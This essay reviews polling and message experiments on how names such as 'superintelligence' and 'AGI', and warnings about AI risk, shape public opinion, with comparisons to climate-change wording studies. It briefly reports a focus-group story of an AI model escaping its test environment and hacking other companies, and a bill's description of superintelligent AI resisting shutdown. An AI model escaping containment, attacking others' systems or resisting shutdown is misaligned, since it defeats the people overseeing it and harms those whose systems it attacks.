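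The low rank may not be due to the name. Many people who work on AI risk expect "superintelligence" to sound like science fiction, but the definition may have caused the same reaction, since it was the only one of the 16 short definitions to include the word "hypothetical". Participants may also have reasonably worried more about deepfakes they had already seen than about a machine that nobody had built. To find out whether the name mattered, Travis M. would have needed a group that read the same scenario under a different name.

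People's general level of worry about AI also seems to affect their answers to every question. The 16 ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Someone who rates superintelligence as very worrying probably gave similar ratings to job losses and scams, so her rating of superintelligence is a good indication of how she feels about AI as a whole.

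### Polls on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's group, organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Five Nobel laureates signed, along with the actor Stephen Fry and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

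The institute released a poll alongside the statement. Its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, reported that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults about "superhuman AI". Respondents read a long description of systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". According to the description, these systems could outmanoeuvre human organisations, for instance in a military campaign, and design better versions of themselves. Respondents also read that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics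 warned of "extreme risks".

"Superhuman AI", as described here, can fairly be treated as another name for superintelligence. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute says the poll concerned systems people often call AGI and superintelligence. But if respondents were reacting to a description under a different name, the result cannot show how Americans react to the word "superintelligence".

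Tegmark's 95% is less fair because it counts everyone except the 5% who wanted the technology developed "as quickly as possible". That includes about 11% who would have left development to normal business processes and others who had no firm view. The 64% also combines two positions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed and 34% would accept it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The article discloses that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

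#### Superhuman and expert-level AI

Bryson Gillette also described "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. This is roughly what many people mean by AGI. The answers about the two technologies differed:

| How should companies develop it? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
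| Total | 57% | 64% |

Opposition in the broad sense was seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, and support for a permanent ban was 13 points higher. These differences can't be attributed to the label alone, because the descriptions changed too. The critics' "significant risks" became "extreme risks", and respondents also read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. Everyone answered about both, so some people may have given a stricter answer about superhuman AI because it was obviously more powerful.

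Before this, respondents seem to have rated possible benefits and risks of each technology. Bryson Gillette remarks that Americans were less enthusiastic about the benefits of superhuman AI, but the two lists of benefits were mostly different. The expert-level list included curing diseases, which 83% thought was a good reason to develop the technology. The superhuman list included space exploration and colonisation, at 56%, and expanding human capabilities and consciousness, at 53%. When the stated consequence was about the same, the label and description made little difference to the answers. Competing with other countries was the only benefit on both lists, and 60% thought it a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% for superhuman AI. Similarly, about 63% thought a massive concentration of wealth and power was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 65% said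 the same about superhuman AI concentrating power in whoever creates it.

The poll also gives some reason to doubt that people dismiss very advanced AI as science fiction. About half of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, and 67% thought somebody would eventually develop it. However, the poll used a plain description, and people might be more sceptical of the word "superintelligence".

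Two-thirds (66%) thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, the same share as for loss of control. The other four risks scored between 61% and 65%, so the order is not very meaningful. Superintelligence ranked 13th in the Clearer Thinking study, but that list also included scams and surveillance, while Bryson Gillette's respondents considered only the risks of superhuman AI. AI also ranks lower as a cause of extinction when people can choose other causes. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* survey (August 2025), people could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war. People can consider extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI and still think another cause is more likely.

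#### Asking about superintelligence by name

Other polls did use the word "superintelligence". The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned one from YouGov two years before the Future of Life Institute ran what it thought was probably the first large public survey on attitudes to developing such systems. In September 2023, YouGov asked 1,118 Americans whether regulation should aim to "actively prevent AI superintelligence", as Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.

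Bryson Gillette adopted the term "superintelligent AI" in a later poll of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. The firm defined it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

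The drop from 64% in 2025 to this 58% does not show that "superintelligent" is a less alarming word than "superhuman". The drop is probably not just chance, since sampling error alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about 3.7 points between polls of these sizes. But the polls differed in more than wording. The 2025 poll covered all adults, and the later one only registered voters. The 64% also includes people who would accept the technology once it was safe, some of whom may not count themselves as opponents. In addition, the polls were a year apart, and news about AI in that time may have changed people's views.

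A poll from the same month found a higher figure. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would temporarily halt "advanced" AI development and permanently ban "superintelligent" programs. Of those polled, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The question joins two proposals, so someone who supports only one of them could not answer accurately.

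A Politico poll that September asked about plain "AI" and found 48% in favour of pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% against, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. At first sight, adding "superintelligent" increased support by 20 points. But 21% of people in the Politico poll took neither side, compared with 7% in the other. Among those who did take a side, support was

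48 ÷ (48 + 31) ≈ 61% for the Politico question

68 ÷ (68 + 25) ≈ 73% for the bill

Leaving out the undecided removes about eight of the 20 points. The remaining 12 could come from the word, the permanent ban, the bill's promise of a new regulator or the difference between likely voters and the general public.

### What a definition can do

Most of these pollsters had good reason to define their terms. Many respondents would not know what superintelligence is, and by the end of September 2026 the US government was using "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. But a definition can frighten people by itself. Someone who has never heard the word "superintelligence" can still dislike the idea of AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and the result will look like a reaction to "superintelligence".

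The examples in a definition matter too. Bryson Gillette's 2026 definition used strategy and persuasion as examples, two abilities that a machine could use against people. Medicine and engineering would have been just as accurate, and fewer people might have opposed the technology if the definition had used those instead.

Some definitions also include the danger itself. The Sanders and Casar bill describes superintelligent programs as able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. If the pollster repeated that description, the high support is not surprising, since few people would defend a machine after hearing that it might resist being shut down.

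The "singularity" is a clearer example because two organisations defined it differently. The polling company Morning Consult defined it as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* describes it as an event in which AI becomes a superintelligent entity that can improve itself repeatedly and escape human control. Of the 1,787 readers who answered the magazine's poll, 46% wanted to stop AI development now, 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards existed, and only 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. These readers chose to take part, so they do not represent the public. Even if most people in a representative sample opposed the technology, that would be little evidence about the effect of the word "singularity", because the definition itself mentions escaping human control.

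Extra detail does not always push answers in one direction. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports the results of an AI Policy Institute poll that used a short and a more detailed question to ask whether people would prefer to slow AI development down or speed it up. In both versions 72% preferred slowing down, but the share who preferred speeding up was 8% in the short version and 15% in the detailed one. The additional detail seems to have helped undecided people choose a side without changing the majority's answer.

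### Who recognises "AGI" and "singularity"

A name can evoke only what people already associate with it. In Morning Consult's *AI Users Support a Pause As Singularity Fears Ramp Up*, about three in five US adults said they had seen, heard or read at least something about artificial general intelligence, and about two in five said they were aware of AI singularity. The survey probably dates from 2023, since two in three adults had never used AI tools. Recognition of both terms has very likely grown with news coverage since then, but it is unclear by how much.

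Plain "AI" was already far better known. In a Public First poll of 2,052 US adults, also taken early in the ChatGPT period, only 7% said they were not familiar with it. But it is easy to claim familiarity with a term, or to say one has heard "at least something" about it. Someone who knows the words "artificial" and "intelligence" may well feel that she has heard of artificial general intelligence. Pollsters could check for this by including an invented term, such as "artificial lateral intelligence", and counting how many people claim to know it.

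People can also recognise a term without knowing what it means. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 62% of Americans said they understood what AI is at least a fair amount, while 34% said they understood it not very much or not at all. If a third of the public is unsure about "AI", the share who could explain "AGI" is probably small.

Morning Consult's figures contain a useful clue about how people answer questions on unfamiliar terms. Roughly three in five adults were concerned about the possibility of AGI achieving singularity, but only two in five were aware of the concept. Even if everyone who knew of the singularity was worried about it, at least one adult in five was worried about something they had not been aware of before the survey:

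60% − 40% = 20%

These people make up at least a third of everyone who was concerned. Unless they were guessing, they were reacting to the explanation in the questionnaire or to their general feelings about AI. The results for AGI also suggest this. About as many people were concerned about AGI as about the singularity, although more had heard of AGI and the singularity is supposed to be more dramatic. Morning Consult's headline, *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, makes this sound like a settled belief, but many respondents may have formed it only seconds before answering.

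#### People who think AGI already exists

Some people recognise the term "AGI" but apply it to current systems. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes a nationally representative US survey that the Sentience Institute ran between 2021 and 2023. According to BroBible's summary of a *New Scientist* report, 30% of the 3,500 respondents believed there was already an AGI that could perform any task a human can. If that is right, almost a third of people would take a question about whether companies should develop AGI to be about something that already exists. They might oppose it because they dislike their chatbot, or see no point in opposing something that has already happened.

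*Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) compares two surveys that also used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). They asked nearly 500 Americans in March 2021 and nearly 500 others in April 2023 about a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. Respondents agreed that AGI could be built, and agreed more weakly that somebody should build it.

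Only five months after the second survey, 63% of people in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. The two results might mean that "AGI" sounds acceptable and "superintelligence" sounds dangerous, although Vox used the terms almost interchangeably in reporting the poll. They could also reflect people's tendency to agree with survey statements, especially on subjects they have not thought about much. Agreeing meant supporting the technology in one survey and opposing it in the other, so this tendency would raise support in one and opposition in the other even if the two names had the same effect. A pollster could avoid this by offering the two sides as alternatives, for example "companies should be free to build it" and "the government should prevent it".

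People's knowledge of AI may matter more than any of these terms. Bryson Gillette tested its 2025 respondents on what current systems can do. Among those who scored highly, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored poorly. This 31-point gap is far larger than the seven-point gap between expert-level and superhuman AI. Travis M. found no such link between knowledge and concern, but he relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge. Such estimates seem to be rather different from quiz scores, since people in Bryson Gillette's poll who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were unusually open to unrestricted development.

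### Telling the name from the definition

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the polling, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions. The review draws on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. Still, a published split-ballot comparison of "AGI", "superintelligence" or "singularity" with a plain phrase is hard to find. The GovAI survey that compared "AI", "AI and robots" and "robots" had the right design, but its names were too ordinary to show whether terms like "superintelligence" change how the public sees AI's risks.

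The same design would work for advanced AI if the researchers varied the name and the definition separately. Half of the respondents would read about "superintelligence" and half about "advanced AI". Within each half, some would read that the system is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and the others would read the same definition with the addition that it may resist being shut down. The percentages opposed to building it might look like this (the figures are invented):

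| Name | Smarter than humans | Smarter than humans and may resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| "advanced AI" | 55% | 66% |
| "superintelligence" | 58% | 69% |

The label effect is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the definition is the average difference between the columns:

label effect = [(58 − 55) + (69 − 66)] ÷ 2 = 3 points

effect of the definition = [(66 − 55) + (69 − 58)] ÷ 2 = 11 points

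In this example, a poll on "advanced AI" (55%) and a poll on "superintelligence" that may resist shutdown (69%) differ by 14 points, but the name accounts for only three of them.

Researchers could also vary the definition without recruiting more people. About 8,700 people would still be enough to detect a three-point difference between two names, because the researchers can split each name's group between the two definitions. They would need a larger sample only to test whether the name matters more under one definition than under the other. This is plausible, since the name may add little to a definition that is already frightening.

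## Experiments that change the message rather than the name

Researchers have tested different messages about AI more often than different names for it. The message experiments cannot measure the effect of a name, but they show how much opinion changes when people receive new facts and arguments. A new name provides no new facts or arguments, so it should usually change opinion less.

### One sentence

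*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) describes a test of very short messages in a nationally representative US survey. Some respondents read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could spell the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither message, 59% among those who read the hopeful one and 55% among those who read the alarming one.

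Some respondents also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures did not affect their opinions on developing, funding or banning AI. This counts against the idea that a name like "superintelligence" changes people's views by reminding them of a film, since a word is unlikely to have more effect than a picture from the film itself. But the pictures could have made people uneasy without changing those opinions.

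### Five headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI catastrophes, with the opening lines of the articles. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

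The researchers wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, as many critics of AGI believe. In February 2024 they asked 3,000 Americans how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They later realised that this question combined several judgements, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

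The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed answers compared with the control group. Because the answers use different scales, the last column gives each change as a percentage of the scale's range. For example, a change of 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 is 0.28 ÷ 4 = 7.0%.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change in points | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | +0.28 (1 to 5) | +7.0% |
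| | June | +0.25 (1 to 5) | +6.3% |
| | June | +0.31 (1 to 10) | +3.4% |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | +0.18 (1 to 5) | +4.5% |
| | June | +0.12 (1 to 5) | +3.0% |
| | June | +0.14 (1 to 10) | +1.6% |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | +0.36 (1 to 10) | +4.0% |
| | June | +0.07 (1 to 10) | +0.8% |
| Impact of present harms | May | −0.42 (1 to 10) | −4.7% |
| | June | +0.11 (1 to 10) | +1.2% |

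After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, only three of these changes were clearly significant: the two increases in ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe on the five-point scale, and the February increase in ratings of its capability to cause present harms. If catastrophe headlines distracted people from present harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the May impact rating fell, and the drop narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051).

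The June experiment was larger and did not replicate the drop found in May. Its reported p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a drop as large as May's is unlikely.

These results concern what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as people, points out that the results don't show whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That diversion was the more important part of the critics' case. A minister can neglect biased hiring software because her advisers keep talking about extinction, even if voters worry about both.

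People in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and thought those harms more likely, but they rated the impact of the two roughly equally. The questions did not measure worry, although the headline of the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents the results as a finding about alarm. It would be safer to conclude that people found catastrophe less probable than present harms.

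In their main article, Hoes and Gilardi do not report the size of any effects from the other two sets of headlines. They included a petition for responsible AI development in their first two experiments and asked about support for AI policies in the second, but the main article omits those results too. It therefore shows that catastrophe headlines changed beliefs about what AI can do, but not whether they made anyone more willing to act.

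### A newspaper article

Full articles had larger effects in an American experiment from May 2024, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. All respondents read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, including more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work and personalised teaching. Another read a 405-word article on its risks in the same areas, such as that students might never learn to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers. The control group read only the definition.

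The researchers measured the effects on scales from 1 to 7:

| What people rated | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI's future effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant fall | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

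The article on risks also reduced trust in science by 0.22 points, while the one on benefits did not increase it. The paper reports the same effects, +0.24 and −0.67, for support for AI development and for the question of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so one of the two results may be wrong.

The article on risks had two to three times the effect of the article on benefits. People may respond more to risks than to benefits, but the researchers wrote only one article of each kind, and the one on risks may just have been more vivid.

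The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group, which had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who had read about benefits and 877 who had read about risks. If the groups started out equal, the rule and an attention check removed about a third of the people who received an article. Those who remained were probably more patient than the control group, and perhaps more interested in AI. Comparing the two article groups with each other is therefore more reliable than comparing either with the control group.

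The article on risks changed support for regulation only about a quarter as much as it changed beliefs about AI's effects (0.21 points compared with 0.80). Perhaps many people already wanted regulation, as they did in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. Or people may have come to expect more harm without thinking the federal government would prevent it.

Good news about a narrower subject can affect views on regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, lowered support for regulation, and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI-based technology.

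### An evening at Harvard

The longest message came from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that artificial superintelligence would kill us all. He spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from academics and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

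Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how 89 audience members answered questions before and after the event. On average, they put the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded at 50.5% before and 56.9% after. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

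The people who had heard least about the subject changed most:

| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing.) The expert row covers two people who lowered their estimates, too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing. The pattern among the other groups is stronger and fits the idea that wording matters more when people know less.

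Kestin and Soares also report likelihood ratios, which can look more impressive than they are. Among the people who had heard a little, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance that all nine changes would be rises is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, hence their ratio of 512 to 1. This is good evidence that the changes were not random in direction, but it cannot show what caused them.

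The survey needed a control group for that. Some of the audience might have changed their answers because they had spent an hour thinking about AI, whatever Soares had argued. Others may have given a higher number out of politeness, though the survey was anonymous. Also, 40 of the 129 people who answered beforehand did not complete the second survey, and anyone Soares had annoyed or bored was probably less likely to fill it in.

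The audience was also unusual. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their average estimate was 50.5% before Soares spoke. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. In a national poll that year, 70% of voters agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 93% of this audience before the talk. Such an audience may be easier to persuade because it is already sympathetic, or harder because most of its members already agree. The average rise of six points is therefore a poor guide to how the same talk would affect a random sample of Americans.

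Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, so it would help if someone else repeated the experiment. A better version would randomly assign volunteers to one of two talks of equal length on different subjects, then ask everyone the same questions.

### The effects on one scale

Dividing each change by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison with the effects of names:

| What changed | What people rated | Change as a share of the scale |
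|---|---|---|
| Five headlines on catastrophe | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +3.4% to +7.0% |
| An article on benefits | AI's future effects | +6.7% |
| An article on risks | AI's future effects | −13.3% |
| An article on risks | Support for developing AI | −11.2% |
| An article on risks | Importance of federal regulation | +3.5% |
| An hour-long event, without a control group | Probability of catastrophe | +6.4% |
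| "Robots" instead of "AI" | Need for careful management | −2.3%, not significant |
| "Sophisticated statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Trust in a system that evaluates a worker | +18.8% |

Percentage of the scale is a crude unit for comparing effects. In Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment, the same headlines moved judgements of AI's capability by 6.3% of a five-point scale but only 3.4% of a ten-point one, so differences of a few percentage points between rows mean little. The Harvard event moved people less than the newspaper article did, but this doesn't show that talks are weaker than articles, because the two studies asked different people different questions.

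The last row is surprising because changing one system's name had a larger effect than a whole article on AI's dangers. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two effects, since Langer and colleagues' groups were small and this was among the largest differences they found. Their participants were also judging a single invented system that they knew almost nothing about, and the term "statistical model" gives people some information about how it works. Opinions about whether to develop AI at all are less likely to depend on one word.

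The results of the message experiments suggest that labels will have small effects on those broad opinions. A 400-word article moved support for development by about a tenth of the scale, and the alarming sentence moved it by about three percentage points. If a name alone had half the effect of that sentence, or 1.5 points, detecting it would take about 17,400 people per wording, more than in all three Zurich experiments combined.

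This is not a strict upper limit. A reader sees an article once but may see a name several times a day for years, and a government or company can put the name in places where no argument about AI would appear. None of the experiments tested that kind of repetition.

### From worry to action

The messages that worry people most may not be the ones that make them sign petitions or write to their representatives, just as the most worrying alternatives to "godlike AI" were not the most acceptable. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

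They used a method called *maximum difference scaling*. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling of the four. Each message therefore appeared about

1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,543 times

A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. If people chose a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 700 times (invented figures) in 3,543 appearances, its score would be (1,200 − 700) ÷ 3,543, or about 14%.

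Messages about jobs had the highest average, followed by those about children. The messages about children were the most consistent, so their exact wording mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This ranking doesn't show that messages about extinction fail to move people. Participants chose a worst message each time they chose a best one, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 make people readier to act. Since nobody answered without seeing the messages, the test also can't show whether the warnings about extinction worked better than no message. Trippenbach and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging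 the public.

They also offer three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers that they can't relate to their own lives. The third fits best. The researchers' own example of a story that caught the public's attention was a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, which a parent can picture more easily than an AI takeover. Avoiding reminders of death can hardly explain the result, since that story is about a death and weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk.

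Although the jobs theme succeeded, people in focus groups cared a lot about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Choosing a message as "compelling" in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician.

#### Willingness to act in Britain

A British trial measured willingness to act more directly. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI in March 2026. It then scored their willingness to act on an index:

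| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the index to give the most effective harm that score. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and the real gap between the harms may be small. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the post does not break the signatures down by harm.

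Jobs ranked well above extinction in both this trial and the American one. However, the American test had no message on the environment, and jobs might not have ranked first if it had. When Social Change Lab sought money for message tests on AI risk, it acknowledged that messages that work in an experiment might not mobilise people in the real world (Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*).

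The forum post claims that real events confirm the ranking. About 300 people joined a London protest about extinction risk in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. But joining a march takes much more effort than signing a petition, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. A message that does badly with the public can evidently still persuade politicians. The post credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with getting more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support safety measures by warning of catastrophic risk.

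#### Adding a real incident

Warnings of catastrophe may work better if people hear about something else first. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants use a dial or an on-screen control to register their reactions while they listen to a message.

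In late July the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks had seemed like conjecture in July but now seemed plausible.

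The August script differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" where the July script said AI makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious doesn't report scores or the number of participants, so its "sizable persuasive effect" can't be compared with the effects of headlines or articles.

After hearing about Hugging Face, participants mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the resemblance to science fiction makes people reject warnings about AI. For these participants, the resemblance seems to have provided a familiar way to understand the warning, perhaps because they had just heard about a real case.

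These results don't contradict Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking. Their respondents judged short messages about extinction against messages about jobs and children, whereas Engagious' script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children and covered catastrophe only later. Extinction may make a poor opening but a reasonable second argument. To test this, researchers would need to give randomly chosen groups the same messages in different orders.

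Participants in the July groups supported six specific policies, such as incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. So it may be unnecessary to frighten people before asking them to support a law. But wording mattered to conservatives, who were more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation".

#### Who ran the message tests

Trippenbach and colleagues' test came from the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which work on AI risk, and Blue State, a campaign agency. They wanted to find ways to mobilise the public. They take existential risk seriously, so they presumably did not want messages about it to do badly. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes and may have written better messages about them.

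Engagious is a commercial firm that tests messages for clients. Its summary does not say who commissioned or paid for the AI research. The client apparently wanted support for regulation, because the firm calls its favoured script "pro-safety" and the other the "opposition" script. It reports that the opposition script, about AI's benefits for health, food and the economy, contained weak arguments. A script written by people who hoped it would fail to persuade is a poor test of optimistic messages about AI, especially since the article on benefits in the *Science Communication* experiment did make people more positive.

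### How long the effects last

None of the published results from Zurich, Harvard, *Science Communication*, Engagious or Trippenbach and colleagues includes a later survey of the same people. The first three found differences in people's answers soon after reading or listening, which may have faded by the next day. Hou and colleagues' articles on AI's dangers had the same limitation. Surveying the Harvard audience again a month later would be especially useful, to find out whether the newcomers who raised their estimates kept them there.

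Evidence from outside the experiments is too unclear to fill the gap. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent experts signed public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. But people can worry about something without searching for it. The forum post cites a Seismic finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, describe it as steady at around 60% in various polls. The surveys may have asked different questions, and neither figure comes from following the same people after they heard a warning.

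## What happened when other hazards were renamed

Most experiments on AI's names and messages recorded people's answers soon after a single reading. Other hazards have had rival names in everyday use for years, and researchers have compared how people respond to the different names. The best-studied are climate change, mad cow disease, fracking and driver-assistance systems in cars. Some of the effects are larger than those in the AI experiments, but in several studies the researchers changed more than the name.

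### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, put a question to 2,267 American adults in the spring of 2009. Half of them read that the world's temperature may have been "going up" over the past 100 years, a phenomenon sometimes called "global warming". The other half read that it may have been "changing", a phenomenon sometimes called "climate change". Everyone then said whether they thought this had been happening, on a seven-point scale. The table shows the share who leaned towards yes or were surer than that:

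| Respondents | "Global warming" | "Climate change" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% | +6.3 points |
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% | +16.2 points |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% | −0.5 points |
| Independents | 69.5% | 74.0% | +4.5 points |

Belief among Republicans was 16 points higher when the problem was called "climate change," which most believed in, than when it was called "global warming," which most doubted. With about 365 Republicans per wording, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference among Independents was not statistically significant, but its margin of error is about eight points, so the name may have affected them too.

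Schuldt and colleagues suggest that a cold spell seems to contradict "global warming", whereas "climate change" fits any unusual weather. "Global warming" also more strongly implies that humans are responsible, which many conservatives doubted. If this explanation is right, people respond more to a name's literal meaning than to the feeling it evokes. The wording may have had no effect on Democrats because nearly all of them already believed climate change was real, or because their views were firmer.

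This effect can't be attributed to the name alone, because the question also replaced "going up" with "changing". A temperature that has gone up has also changed, so the second claim is easier to accept. A Republican who thinks the climate has always fluctuated can consistently reject "going up" and accept "changing". The researchers doubt that knowledge of the technical difference between the two names explains the result, because education did not alter the effect. But people can recognize that "going up" is a stronger claim than "changing" whatever their level of education.

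Those studies also asked whether something is happening, not how dangerous it is. In *Global warming vs. climate change, taxes vs. prices* (2011), Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick asked Americans how serious the problem was and found no overall difference between the two names. Republicans rated the problem as more serious when it was called "climate change", and Democrats when it was called "global warming", so the two effects cancelled out in the average.

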